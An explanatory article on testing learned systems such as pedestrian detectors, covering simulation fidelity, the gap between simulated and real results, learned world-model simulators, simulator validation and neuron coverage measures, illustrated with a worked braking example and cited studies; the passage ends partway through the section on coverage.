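# Testing learned systems with simulation, coverage measures and automated search for failures

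## What makes a learned system hard to test?

A learned system is a machine, or part of one, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The pedestrian detector in a modern car is one example, and the software that steers a military drone may be another. Engineers test these systems, like any others, by putting them in chosen situations and checking what they do. But there are too many situations to try, and a good result in one is weak evidence about similar ones. Testers therefore run learned systems in simulators, measure how much of the space of situations their tests have reached, and use search algorithms to look for failures that nobody thought of.

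The system under test is the one whose behaviour the testers want to judge, either the learned system alone, such as a car's detector, or the larger machine containing it, such as the whole car. Operating conditions are everything outside the system that can affect its behaviour, such as weather, other road users and sensor noise. No car works in all of them, so the maker declares an operational design domain, the set of operating conditions in which the system should work. For example, the domain might be city streets below 60 km/h, by day or night, without snow.

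### A car, a pedestrian and an unusual coat

Take an invented case. A car travels at speed v when a pedestrian steps into the road at distance d ahead. For a delay t the car carries on at full speed, while the detector registers the pedestrian and the brakes engage. Then it slows at a constant rate a. It covers v·t during the delay and v²/(2a) under braking, so it hits the pedestrian if

v·t + v²/(2a) > d.

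Let v be 15 m/s (54 km/h), a 7 m/s² and d 30 m. Braking alone takes about 16.1 m. With a delay of 0.5 s, the car stops after about 23.6 m, more than six metres short of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian wears an unusual coat and the learned detector takes 1.5 s, the car needs about 38.6 m and is still moving at about 11 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian. The brakes, speed and distance are unchanged, and all of them lie within the operational design domain. The coat is an unplanned condition, meaning a condition or combination of conditions that the written test plan did not include.

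Real cars have shown something close to this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, drove three 2023 models at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy in the dark and published the results in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The researchers varied the dummy's clothes and the light on the crosswalk. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The other two cars hit it in more than four runs out of five, and neither slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, arranged like those on roadworkers' outfits.

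| Average speed reduction, low beams | No added light | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, black clothing | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Honda CR-V, white clothing | 0% | 95% | 62% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, black clothing | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Mazda CX-5, white clothing | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Mazda CX-5, reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
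| Mazda CX-5, reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Honda had earned a good rating, "advanced", for night-time braking in the standard IIHS test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. The motoring organisation AAA also tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside workers wear. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports results ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. The IIHS tests show that clothing matters a great deal, but IIHS could not explain why the strips interfered with detection in two of its three cars, so it remains unclear how far the learned part of the detector is responsible.

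### Interpolation and where it breaks down

Testers of ordinary machines rarely need to try every condition. They test a few points and interpolate, that is, they estimate the behaviour in between. The braking formula shows why they can. Suppose a tester measures a stopping distance of 16.3 m at 12 m/s and 32.1 m at 18 m/s, with the delay fixed at 0.5 s. A straight line between the two points predicts 24.2 m at 15 m/s, which is about 0.6 m more than the true figure of 23.6 m. The tester could have calculated a limit on this error in advance, because the physics of braking gives the curvature of the true function. The error of a straight line across a gap of width h is at most h²/8 times the largest curvature, which here is 1/a. With h = 6 m/s and a = 7 m/s², that limit is 0.64 m.

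Engineers can also use physics to predict where a system's behaviour will change abruptly. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), written for the department's own test teams, gives two examples. An aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near Mach 1, the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication degrades sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Engineers know about both points and run extra tests around them. For most machine learning, the department wrote, no physical or empirical theory predicts where such changes will occur.

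In the example, the learned part of the car affects the delay t, which depends on the image that reaches the detector. Nobody has a bound on how quickly t can change from one coat to the next, or a natural scale for ordering the coats. Standard statistical test design assumes that the response is continuous and that the scatter at the tested points limits the error between them. The Department of Defense warned that these methods overestimate how predictable learned systems are and miss their worst behaviour.

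The IIHS table has a small example of this. If someone had tested the Honda against white clothing only with no added light and at 20 lux, a straight line between the two results would have predicted a speed reduction of 31% at 10 lux. The measured average was 95%. Some of the difference may be scatter between runs. The error was on the safe side here, because the car slowed more than predicted. If the speed reduction had dipped at 10 lux instead of peaking, the same two tests would have missed a failure between two passes.

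Very small changes to an input can alter a learned system's output. In extreme cases, shifting an image by one pixel is enough to change a classifier's answer, according to *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026). In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. They took about 14,000 picture questions, altered each picture in ways that should not affect the answer, and compared the model's answers before and after. Shifting the picture horizontally or vertically changed the answer in 6.2% of trials, and about 17% of the pictures had at least one shift that did so. Across every kind of alteration, 37.6% of the pictures had at least one that changed the answer, but this figure includes a harsher test in which the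 researchers printed misleading text on the pictures. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable when the pictures were altered.

The direction of the flips matters to a tester as much as their number. Shifting turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so the average score hardly moved even though hundreds of individual answers changed. The Department of Defense accordingly wants test teams to measure average and worst-case performance separately, probably with different methods. It also notes that if tiny differences in input matter, a tester on a real track may be unable to repeat a failed run, because no two runs give the sensor exactly the same image.

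A failure region is a connected set of operating conditions in which the system fails. In the braking formula, with v, a and d as above, every delay longer than about 0.93 s ends in a collision and every shorter one does not, so there is a single failure region and testers can calculate its edge. With a learned detector, the edges of acceptable performance may be scattered throughout the space of conditions, well away from the extremes where testers would normally look.

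### Too many conditions, and a system that changes

Testing more densely soon becomes impractical because the conditions a system may meet can combine in so many ways. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors that an autonomous vehicle may meet, from sun angle and precipitation to surface hardness, wildlife and enemy actions, and puts the possible combinations at "billions to trillions". Twenty factors with only three settings each give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations. At one second per test, running them all would take about 110 years.

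Learned systems are also hard to test because they change. When a developer retrains a detector on pictures of a coat that gave it trouble, the training also adjusts parameters the detector uses for umbrellas and bicycles, so earlier test results for those no longer strictly apply. The Department of Defense noted that, depending on the change, a revised model and its data may have to go through formal validation again. A few systems keep learning after delivery, and the Department described test results for these as only a snapshot. It gave the hypothetical example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, a change an observer might barely notice until the mission crossed brown ground.

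The Department of Defense concluded in the February guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components". It gave five reasons: outputs that are unpredictable in practice, sensitivity to small changes in input, the complexity and opacity of some models, their high-dimensional parameter spaces, and the complicated way outputs depend on training data. Developers also change their systems rapidly, which makes testing even harder.

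Learned systems are much harder to test than ordinary software, though the difference is one of degree. Nobody has tested ordinary software exhaustively either, and the Department of Defense conceded that large conventional programs can also be nearly impossible to analyse in full. But a programmer who writes "brake if the distance is below 30" leaves a visible threshold in the code, and a tester can try 29 and 31. A trained network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, which generally can't be interpreted in terms of inputs and outputs. Mathematical proof is a partial solution, since it can sometimes bound a network's outputs over a whole range of inputs without running each one. The largest case in the February guidebook is a 2018 tool called Neurify, which verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons. Verification at that scale is useful for some controllers, but large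 language models are orders of magnitude larger.

### Simulate thousands of cases, then test the corners live

The approach that the February guidebook quotes predates it. In its 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy*, the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Pentagon, wrote that ensuring an autonomous system responds properly to all possible inputs "will exceed the capability of conventional testing". It proposed that testers explore thousands of cases in simulation and measure the system's performance statistically against the desired standard. Testers would then run real-world tests of corner cases (unusual combinations of conditions near the limits of what the system can handle) spanning the range of performance, to confirm that the simulated and real behaviour match.

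The board offered little evidence that this works. It stated that commercial developers had used the approach successfully, but the only user it named was an Israeli aerospace company that ran large numbers of trials in a robot simulator called Gazebo. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) later argued that statistical sampling of environments and missions will not work for autonomous systems, because testers are unlikely to know how often each condition occurs. It said they must instead search the space of conditions for problem areas. The live tests are also a problem, because agreement at a few live points supports the simulator elsewhere only if behaviour varies smoothly between them, and learned systems break that assumption. The Department of Defense acknowledged that the available methods cannot validate a simulation in regions where there are no live data and behaviour may be highly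 nonlinear. Testers therefore have to measure the difference between simulated and real behaviour, known as the reality gap.

To carry out the board's plan, testers need to write down scenarios, which describe a situation and how it unfolds over time. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguished three levels of detail that the car industry still uses. A functional scenario is written in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out in front of an approaching car at night". A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each a range, such as v from 5 to 20 m/s and d from 10 to 60 m. A concrete scenario gives every variable a single value, such as v = 15 m/s and d = 30 m, and a simulator can run it.

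If the logical scenario, the middle step, has no variable for clothing, no concrete scenario drawn from it will include the coat, even if the testers run millions of them. Menzel and colleagues thought it impossible to write a complete set of requirements for highly automated vehicles, and a list of variables will be incomplete for the same reason.

A scenario also needs pass/fail criteria before it becomes a test case, according to definitions that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from an international safety specification. The rule that decides whether a run passed is called the test oracle. A rule that fails a run only if the car touches the pedestrian would also pass a car that brakes hard for every shadow, so a usable oracle must cover needless stops too. Software that keeps learning is even harder to judge because, in the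 Defense Science Board's view, it has no single correct answer to check against.

Testers must also choose whether the system's actions affect the test. They can replay recorded video to the detector and count how many frames pass before it registers the pedestrian. This is easy, but it can't show whether a slow detection ends in a collision, because the recording continues unchanged whether or not the car brakes. That requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. If the detector is half a second late, the car is 7.5 m closer, the coat fills more of the image, and the next detection may be easier or may come too late to help.

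Simulators make closed-loop tests cheap and safe enough to run by the thousand, including tests no one would stage with a real person, though the Department of Defense regards them as a complement to live testing, not a replacement. Coverage measures calculate what share of a defined set of items the tests have exercised and show which items remain untested. They can reveal that the tests lack a coat only if the set includes clothing. Search methods use the results of earlier runs to choose the next one, steering towards failures or conditions where behaviour changes quickly. Testers can learn the most by using the few live tests they can afford on those failures and conditions.

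## How far can the verdict of each kind of simulator be trusted?

A simulated pass can be trusted only if the real system would have passed too. The likelihood of that depends on the simulator's fidelity (how closely it reproduces sensing, physics and the behaviour of others) and on which parts of the real system the testers kept. They can keep anything from the detector alone, run on a desktop computer with recorded pictures, to a whole car on a closed track. Replacing a part usually makes a test cheaper or safer, but the test can no longer reveal failures that the real part would have caused.

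Practitioners and researchers regard the gap between simulated and real tests as one of their main problems. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 of them for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* and drew seven demands from the answers, including closing this gap.

| Kind of test | What is real | What testers replace | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Detector, sensor recordings | The car's influence on events | Collecting and labelling recordings |
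| Planner with perfect knowledge | Planning software | Sensors, detector, vehicle, other people | Very little per run |
| Software-in-the-loop | All the driving software | Sensors, onboard computers, vehicle, surroundings | Building the virtual world, graphics processors |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Software and onboard computers | Vehicle, surroundings, usually sensors | Test rigs that run no faster than real time |
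| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software, vehicle, its movement | Everything the sensors register | A car, a clear area, precise tracking |
| Mixed reality | Software, vehicle, sensors, background | Chosen objects, such as a pedestrian | The same, plus blending objects in as the car drives |
| Closed track | The whole car and its sensors | Traffic and people | Staff, track time, damaged equipment |

### From recorded pictures to a real coat

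In the earlier example, a car travels at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian 30 m ahead. It stops in time if the delay before braking is below about 0.93 s, but the delay can exceed that limit if the pedestrian is wearing an unusual coat.

Replaying recorded video to the detector keeps the glare and noise of a real camera, which are hard to simulate. If the video runs at 20 frames per second and the brakes engage at once, the car stops just in time when detection takes 18 frames (0.9 s) but hits the pedestrian when it takes 19 (0.95 s). This calculation assumes that the system under test would have received the same pictures, which is false if the recording car braked earlier or drove in another lane. Someone must also have recorded the coat, which is less likely the more unusual the coat is.

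Testers can leave out the detector and tell the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, exactly where everything is. Some simulators of this kind, such as Waymax, draw no realistic pictures, so developers can run very large numbers of them at once, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a newer simulator. In these tests, the pedestrian is a box 30 m ahead, with no coat, and the planner knows about it immediately, so the car stops every time. A tester can produce the collision by adding an artificial delay of 1.5 s, but only if they already suspect that detection might be slow. The method is better suited to finding the planner's own mistakes, such as braking hard for someone who was always going to wait at the kerb.

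Software-in-the-loop testing includes the detector. The simulator draws what the camera would record, the driving software responds, and the simulator moves the virtual car and draws the next picture. CARLA, a widely used open simulator, does this with scenery built by artists. The coat can appear if someone has modelled it, but the detector may not respond to the drawn coat as it would to a real one. Reflective strips, which caused two of the three cars to fail in the IIHS tests, send headlamp light back towards the car. A simulator that draws them as plain white cloth gives the detector a different picture from the one a real camera would record. Since IIHS could not explain the failures, a simulator's builders would not know which optical details to include.

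The Department of Defense warned in its February guidebook that learned systems can be sensitive to features of the data that are irrelevant to people. A simulated image may therefore look right to the engineer who checks it but lack something that changes the system's behaviour.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the software on the computers that the car will carry, so it captures the delays they add. Suppose the total delay on a fast workstation is 0.85 s and the virtual car stops about 1.2 m short of a pedestrian. If the onboard computer adds 0.1 s, the car hits the pedestrian, even though the software and the pictures are the same. In the Department of Defense's view, testing anything other than the actual software on its intended operating system and processors risks missing important failure modes. For a government tester, using the actual software also means buying the rights to it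 and keeping people who can operate it as it changes.

In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives on an empty stretch of ground while its software receives simulated pictures. Its real tyres and brakes determine where it stops. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 4.5 m/s² instead of 7, it needs 32.5 m to stop, even with a delay of 0.5 s, and it drives through the place where the virtual pedestrian stands. A simulator with dry-road braking would have missed this. However, the pictures are still simulated, so the pedestrian's coat looks no more realistic than before.

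Mixed reality keeps the real camera picture and draws only selected objects into it, so the street, the light and the sensor noise are real. The car's headlamps do not light the pedestrian, however, because the pedestrian is drawn. Military testers combine real and simulated elements on a larger scale. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes a spectrum of live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people operating simulated equipment, and constructive means both are simulated. A real drone might share an exercise with a pilot in a flight simulator and dozens of computer-generated vehicles. In the pedestrian example, someone wearing a headset could play the pedestrian and hesitate or run as the real car approached, which a scripted figure would not do.

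Closed-track tests, such as those by the IIHS, use a real coat under real headlamps. But the dummy follows a set path, and other traffic is usually missing. Each run also takes time to set up, so testers can try only a few coats.

### One small car in four kinds of test

Few experiments put the same system through several of these tests. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did so with a small model car that carried a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with light. They built a digital copy of the car and its indoor tracks, and compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and real tests. Infrared cameras measured the real car's position about 100 times a second so that the simulator could draw each picture from the matching position. In the mixed-reality tests, the researchers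 laid virtual obstacles over the live camera picture and, for the lidar, kept the shorter of the real and virtual distances at each pixel.

The experiments covered two driving systems. The first was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and throttle, trained on nearly 180,000 examples of real driving on the first track. The second used a fixed rule, with no learning, to group lidar points into obstacles, and passed their positions to a planner. The easy layout had obstacles on straight sections, while the hard one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The last test took place in a different room, with a track and background that were new to the network. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

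| Failed runs | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, hard layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
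| Lidar system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation produced five failures of the camera network on the hard layout that did not happen in reality, and it missed three in the new room that did. The researchers traced the false failures to the simulated pictures, which were too different from the real ones the network had learned from. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The researchers suggested that the simulator missed failures in the new room because its visuals stayed the same, which hid the change in surroundings that confused the network in reality. Testers could allow for a simulator that was always too pessimistic, but they can't do the same for one that is too strict in one room and too lenient in another.

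The lidar system failed half of its real runs on the hard layout but none of its simulated ones. To find out why, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, and the real car then completed all eight runs. The failures had come from perception, because the lidar detected obstacles late. A test that gave the planner the true positions from the start would have missed this problem. Removing perception also reduced the distance between the simulated and real paths from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

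The vehicle-in-the-loop test, in which a real car receives simulated camera pictures, reproduced turning better than pure simulation but braking slightly worse. In simulation the car's left-turn circle was 45% too small, and using the real car removed this error. The car needed 18 cm to stop in the real-world test, compared with 16 cm in simulation and 23 cm in the vehicle-in-the-loop test. The camera network still failed every run on the hard layout, because its pictures were still simulated.

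Mixed reality did best, though the samples are too small to say how well. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 16% and 84%, so the exact match with the real runs is partly luck. Even the difference between four failures in eight real runs and none in simulation would arise about 8% of the time if the two failure rates were equal. The layouts changed where the obstacles stood and what lay behind them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a drawn coat affects a detector as a real one does. It also gives no evidence about hardware-in-the-loop testing, because the researchers ran the driving software on the same workstation throughout.

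The researchers acknowledged that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expected similar problems, though of a different size, with full-scale cars and industrial simulators. In an older experiment, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Daniel Fremont and colleagues searched in simulation for unsafe behaviour towards a pedestrian, then replayed selected cases with a full-size car on a test track. Most of the simulated failures recurred on the track, but some did not.

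### Simulators that are themselves learned

If the pictures cause most of the trouble, better pictures should help. Developers now learn these from data too, using neural reconstruction, which starts from a recording of a real drive. In a common method called 3D Gaussian splatting, a program fills a virtual scene with soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes, colours and opacity until the scene matches the recorded pictures. It can then draw the street from a slightly different position, as if the car had braked earlier. NVIDIA's NuRec works this way. The company's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* presents it with AlpaSim, an open-source program that runs the closed-loop tests.

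A reconstructed street in which a real pedestrian wore the coat would suit the example very well if the car stayed close to its recorded path. If the car swerves into another lane, the simulator has to render views that were never recorded, and the images can have blur, ghosting, missing regions and floating fragments. Reconstruction also handles walking pedestrians poorly, and it is hard to add anything that was not in the original recording.

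Generative world models are meant to remove these limits. These networks have learned from video to produce the next camera pictures in response to the car's actions. One of them, NVIDIA's OmniDreams, works with AlpaSim. At each step, AlpaSim calculates where the car and other road users have moved and draws a sketch with lines for lanes and boxes for vehicles and people. OmniDreams combines this sketch with a starting image, a text description of the weather and light, and a memory of recent frames to produce realistic pictures. NVIDIA adapted OmniDreams from a general video model by training it on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries.

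In February, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a similar system called the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera pictures. Engineers can change a scene by writing prompts, altering the road layout or changing the car's actions. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Google DeepMind has applied the same idea to robots, using its video generator Veo as the simulator (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*).

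These simulators are attractive because they can show rare events, but there is reason to think they are least reliable for those events. OmniDreams's sketch represents a pedestrian as a box, so the network has to generate the coat's appearance, and how it changes as the headlamps approach, from the starting image and what it learned about clothing. If the training footage contains few reflective strips at night, the network has to base their appearance on more common clothes. The result may look natural but be wrong, and there is no recording of the real event to check it against. A coat drawn to resemble common coats would probably also be easy to detect, so the car would pass the test.

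NVIDIA had a related problem with unusual objects. When its researchers edited one into the starting image, the video often had visual artefacts and inconsistent motion, because the sketch had no box for the object. They made the videos more natural by training another version with some of the boxes randomly removed, so that the network learned to continue the motion of objects that had no box. But the motion of an unusual object, such as an animal on the road, is then extrapolated from training footage rather than calculated from physics.

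Waymo, by contrast, argues that simulators trained only on a company's own drives are limited by that experience, whereas Genie 3 was trained on an extremely large and diverse set of videos and can depict situations Waymo's cars have never met. NVIDIA gave extra weight to rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users in training. Both approaches should make rare things look more realistic. But a detector may still respond to them differently than it would on the road, and Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how closely its simulations agree with real drives.

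*NVIDIA OmniDreams* compares its simulator with another simulator, NuRec. The researchers ran four driving systems through 501 scenes, with images from NuRec in one set of runs and from OmniDreams in the other. The systems ranked in the same order in both sets by their rate of collisions and departures from the road. NVIDIA considers this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful substitute for the real world, because NuRec reproduces the original recording well and the test counted incidents only within 4 m of the recorded path.

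That reading is generous, because three of the four systems were the same model with four, two or one of its cameras switched on, and they finished in the order that almost any reasonable simulator would predict. The 4 m rule also limited the comparison to the region where NuRec works well, which excluded the large deviations that a generative simulator is supposed to handle.

The researchers replayed the same drives in NuRec and OmniDreams and measured how much the resulting videos differed statistically from real footage. Near the recorded path the two were comparable, but farther away NuRec deteriorated quickly while OmniDreams remained much more stable. This supports using generated pictures to simulate swerves. However, the measure only captures whether a set of videos resembles real driving in general, and a video can resemble real driving while showing the wrong thing for that particular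 street.

Generated video also deteriorates over time, because the network builds each new picture on its earlier ones. On the same kind of measure, where lower is better, the improved version of OmniDreams scored 95.5 over the first five seconds of a 20-second drive and 268.4 over the last five. A failure that develops slowly therefore appears in the least realistic part of the run. Generating video also takes a lot of computing. Producing four camera views at up to 105 frames per second took 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors, and the company concedes that reconstruction needs much less.

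### Robots in generated worlds and in real ones

The best direct comparisons between world models and reality come from robotics, where a failed trial usually means a dropped object. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight policies, the learned programs that choose a robot's movements, in closed loop inside a world model. Each policy chose a movement based on the latest generated picture, the world model generated the next picture, and GPT-4o judged from the finished video how well the robot had done. The scores correlated at 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing time on H100 graphics processors.

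*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, with 90 sessions each. This test was easier because the world model received a ready-made sequence of movements and only had to predict the outcome, so an error in a generated picture could not cause the policy to choose a different movement.

These correlations are very high, but they do not show that the predicted success rates are right. Suppose a world model's success rate W depends on the real rate R as

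W = 0.5 + 0.5·R.

Simulated and real success rates can have a correlation of exactly 1 even if a policy that fails every time in reality succeeds in half of its simulated trials. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) requires world models used as evaluators to rank policies correctly and also to predict success rates and a risk profile that match those of the real world.

World models tend to make tasks too easy. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. The researchers took the starting positions from the world model's training distribution, where it should work best. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with reality, using three policies on three tasks, and found that both models made the tasks easier. The experiment was small,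 with five real trials for each combination of policy and task.

*DreamTrue* (2026) shows where some of the excess comes from. The researchers took 240 movement sequences from four policies for two-armed robots and had people judge the generated videos. The reference was a conventional physics simulator, so this again compares simulators. Existing world models often showed a failed grasp as a successful one, most often where real success was rare. The best-fitting line is W = 0.919·R + 0.087, where R is now the success rate in the physics simulator. A policy that succeeds in 10% of trials there would appear to succeed in about 18%, and one that succeeds in 90% would appear to succeed in about 91%. The researchers then trained their own model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully, which cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points and nearly removed the overall bias.

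This bias matters to a tester looking for failures. A driving simulator that shared it might show a car stopping just short of a pedestrian it would really have hit, because the car stopped in time in most of the near-collisions in its training footage. I know of no measurement of this for cars, but the cause would be the same. The simulator would replace rare outcomes with ones that are common in its training data.

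Agreement between simulated and real results may also fail to carry over to new policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. Another survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), says that predicted and real success rates do not always match, and describes the predictions as useful mainly for ranking policies. A ranking helps a developer who has ten versions of a policy and time to try only two on a real robot, but it does not help much in deciding whether the better one is safe.

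### Validating a simulator for a stated use

Whether a simulator is good enough depends on what the tester wants to know. In the Department of Defense's simulation guidebook, verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, validation checks that it represents the real world accurately, and accreditation is an official decision that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. Accreditation for comparing brakes therefore doesn't cover testing detectors at night. For operational tests, the department requires a new accreditation for each new use, although earlier work may shorten the process.

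The guidebook recommends a nine-step procedure from IDA. In the pedestrian example, testers would first write down what the simulator is for, which is predicting whether the car stops for pedestrians at night. They would choose what to measure, such as the detection delay, list the factors likely to affect it, including clothing, and set an acceptable error, perhaps 0.1 s. After estimating how much data they need, they would alternate between simulated and live tests, improving the simulator until it was accurate enough. They would then verify the final version, measure its remaining difference from reality, and decide whether that difference was acceptable for the stated use.

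Differences between simulation and reality are hard to measure with few live runs. The usual statistical method assumes that the two agree, and rejects that assumption only if it would make the data very unlikely. In the new room, the small car's camera network failed all three real runs and passed all three simulated ones. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test gives a 10% probability of a split this extreme if simulation and reality agree, which is above the usual 5% threshold. A tester who relied on the test alone would therefore have found no significant difference, even though every simulated result differed from every real one. The Department of Defense accordingly describes such tests as a guide to the decision, to be weighed with the remaining uncertainty and expert judgement.

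The guidebook also describes a score from 0 to 9, the Model Validation Level, which combines three things: how well the simulator matches the reference data, how trustworthy those data are, and how much of the intended use they cover. The match at each tested condition is

f = exp(−½·((m − r)/s_r)²) · exp(−(s_m − s_r)²/(s_m·s_r)),

where m and r are the simulated and real averages, and s_m and s_r measure how much the results vary. A value of 1 means a perfect match. Suppose real detection delays average 0.5 s and vary by 0.1 s. A simulator that averages 0.6 s with the same variation gets f ≈ 0.61. If its delays also vary by only half as much as the real ones, f falls to about 0.37.

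A score based on averages and variation barely changes when a simulator omits rare failures. Suppose one real detection in a thousand takes about 1.5 s, long enough for a collision, and the rest take about 0.5 s. A simulator that reproduces the ordinary detections perfectly but never produces a slow one still gets f ≈ 0.998. The guidebook recommends combining the score with methods suited to the particular case. For a learned detector, those methods would have to examine the slowest detections separately.

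Some claims about learned simulators are too strong when judged by the rating for the reference data, because a simulator's overall score cannot exceed the level of the best data that testers compared it with. Expert judgement is at level 1, data from software- and hardware-in-the-loop tests at 6, live tests of the system at 8 and data from real operations at 9. Even very close agreement between OmniDreams and NuRec would therefore support a score of 6 at most.

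The Department of Defense's February guidebook suggests building a series of simulators of increasing fidelity and using the more realistic ones to check the less realistic ones. Testers could run thousands of cases with a perfect-knowledge planner, repeat some of them with simulated cameras, and repeat a few on the track. This makes good use of a limited budget, but each step up in fidelity needs its own check. In the small car's case, the first step would have revealed no failures, since the lidar system passed all eight simulated runs both with and without perfect knowledge.

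Checking simulators against each other does not replace live data. Where live tests are impossible, the simulation guidebook allows testers to extrapolate statistically or rely on experts. This is reasonable for braking, but the February guidebook's warning about highly nonlinear regions without live data applies to the detector. A coat that nobody has tried on the track may fall in such a region, even if it looks like a mix of two coats that testers have tried. Repeating the runs with those two coats reduces the random error in their results but adds no information about the untested one.

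Testers can still use a simulator in such a region to decide what to try next. If it shows a collision with the new coat, they can test the coat on the track to find out whether the failure is real. They have much less reason to do so after a simulated pass, so if the simulator misses real failures, the error can go unnoticed for a long time.

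## Does activating more of a neural network's units find more faults?

Programmers can measure how much of an ordinary program their tests have run. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes, and branch coverage is the share of its branches that tests have taken. A gap in coverage shows programmers which code they haven't tested. Suppose one line crashes a program but runs only when the input is one particular number out of four billion. Random tests will almost certainly miss the line, but a coverage report lists it as never run, and a programmer can then write a test that reaches it.

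Code coverage reveals almost nothing about a neural network. Most of a network's code multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results and passes them on, and all of it runs for every picture. The values of the weights, which are data rather than code, determine how the network distinguishes a pedestrian from a shadow. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten random inputs through each of 15 networks and got 100% code coverage every time.

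They proposed counting the network's units instead. A unit, or neuron, calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and turns it into one output number. In a common type called ReLU, the output equals the sum if the sum is positive and is 0 otherwise. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one input x in the test set T:

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|,

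where N is the set of all units. With t = 0.75, the ten inputs that had run all the code activated no more than 33.1% of the units in any network, and only 0.3% in the largest. Pei and colleagues argued that different units tend to detect different features, so an inactive unit may represent a rule that nobody has tested. In a digit-reading network with 268 units, two pictures of the same digit had about 74 active units in common, compared with 46 for two different digits.

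### Full coverage of two units

A very small network shows what full coverage can miss. Its two units calculate ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and it brakes if

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 0.2 > 0,

which is the same as x > 0.2. Suppose it should brake whenever x is above 0. The test x = 1 activates the first unit and x = −1 the second, so neuron coverage at t = 0 is 100%, and the network passes both tests. At x = 0.1 it should brake but doesn't. The tests have missed the whole failure region between 0 and 0.2.

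Similarly, a thousand ordinary coats may activate every unit in the pedestrian detector that the unusual coat does, but at different strengths or in different combinations.

Researchers have proposed finer measures. For k-multisection coverage, testers record the range of each unit's output on the training data, divide it into k equal sections and count the sections that the tests reach:

KMNC = (sections reached) / (k·|N|).

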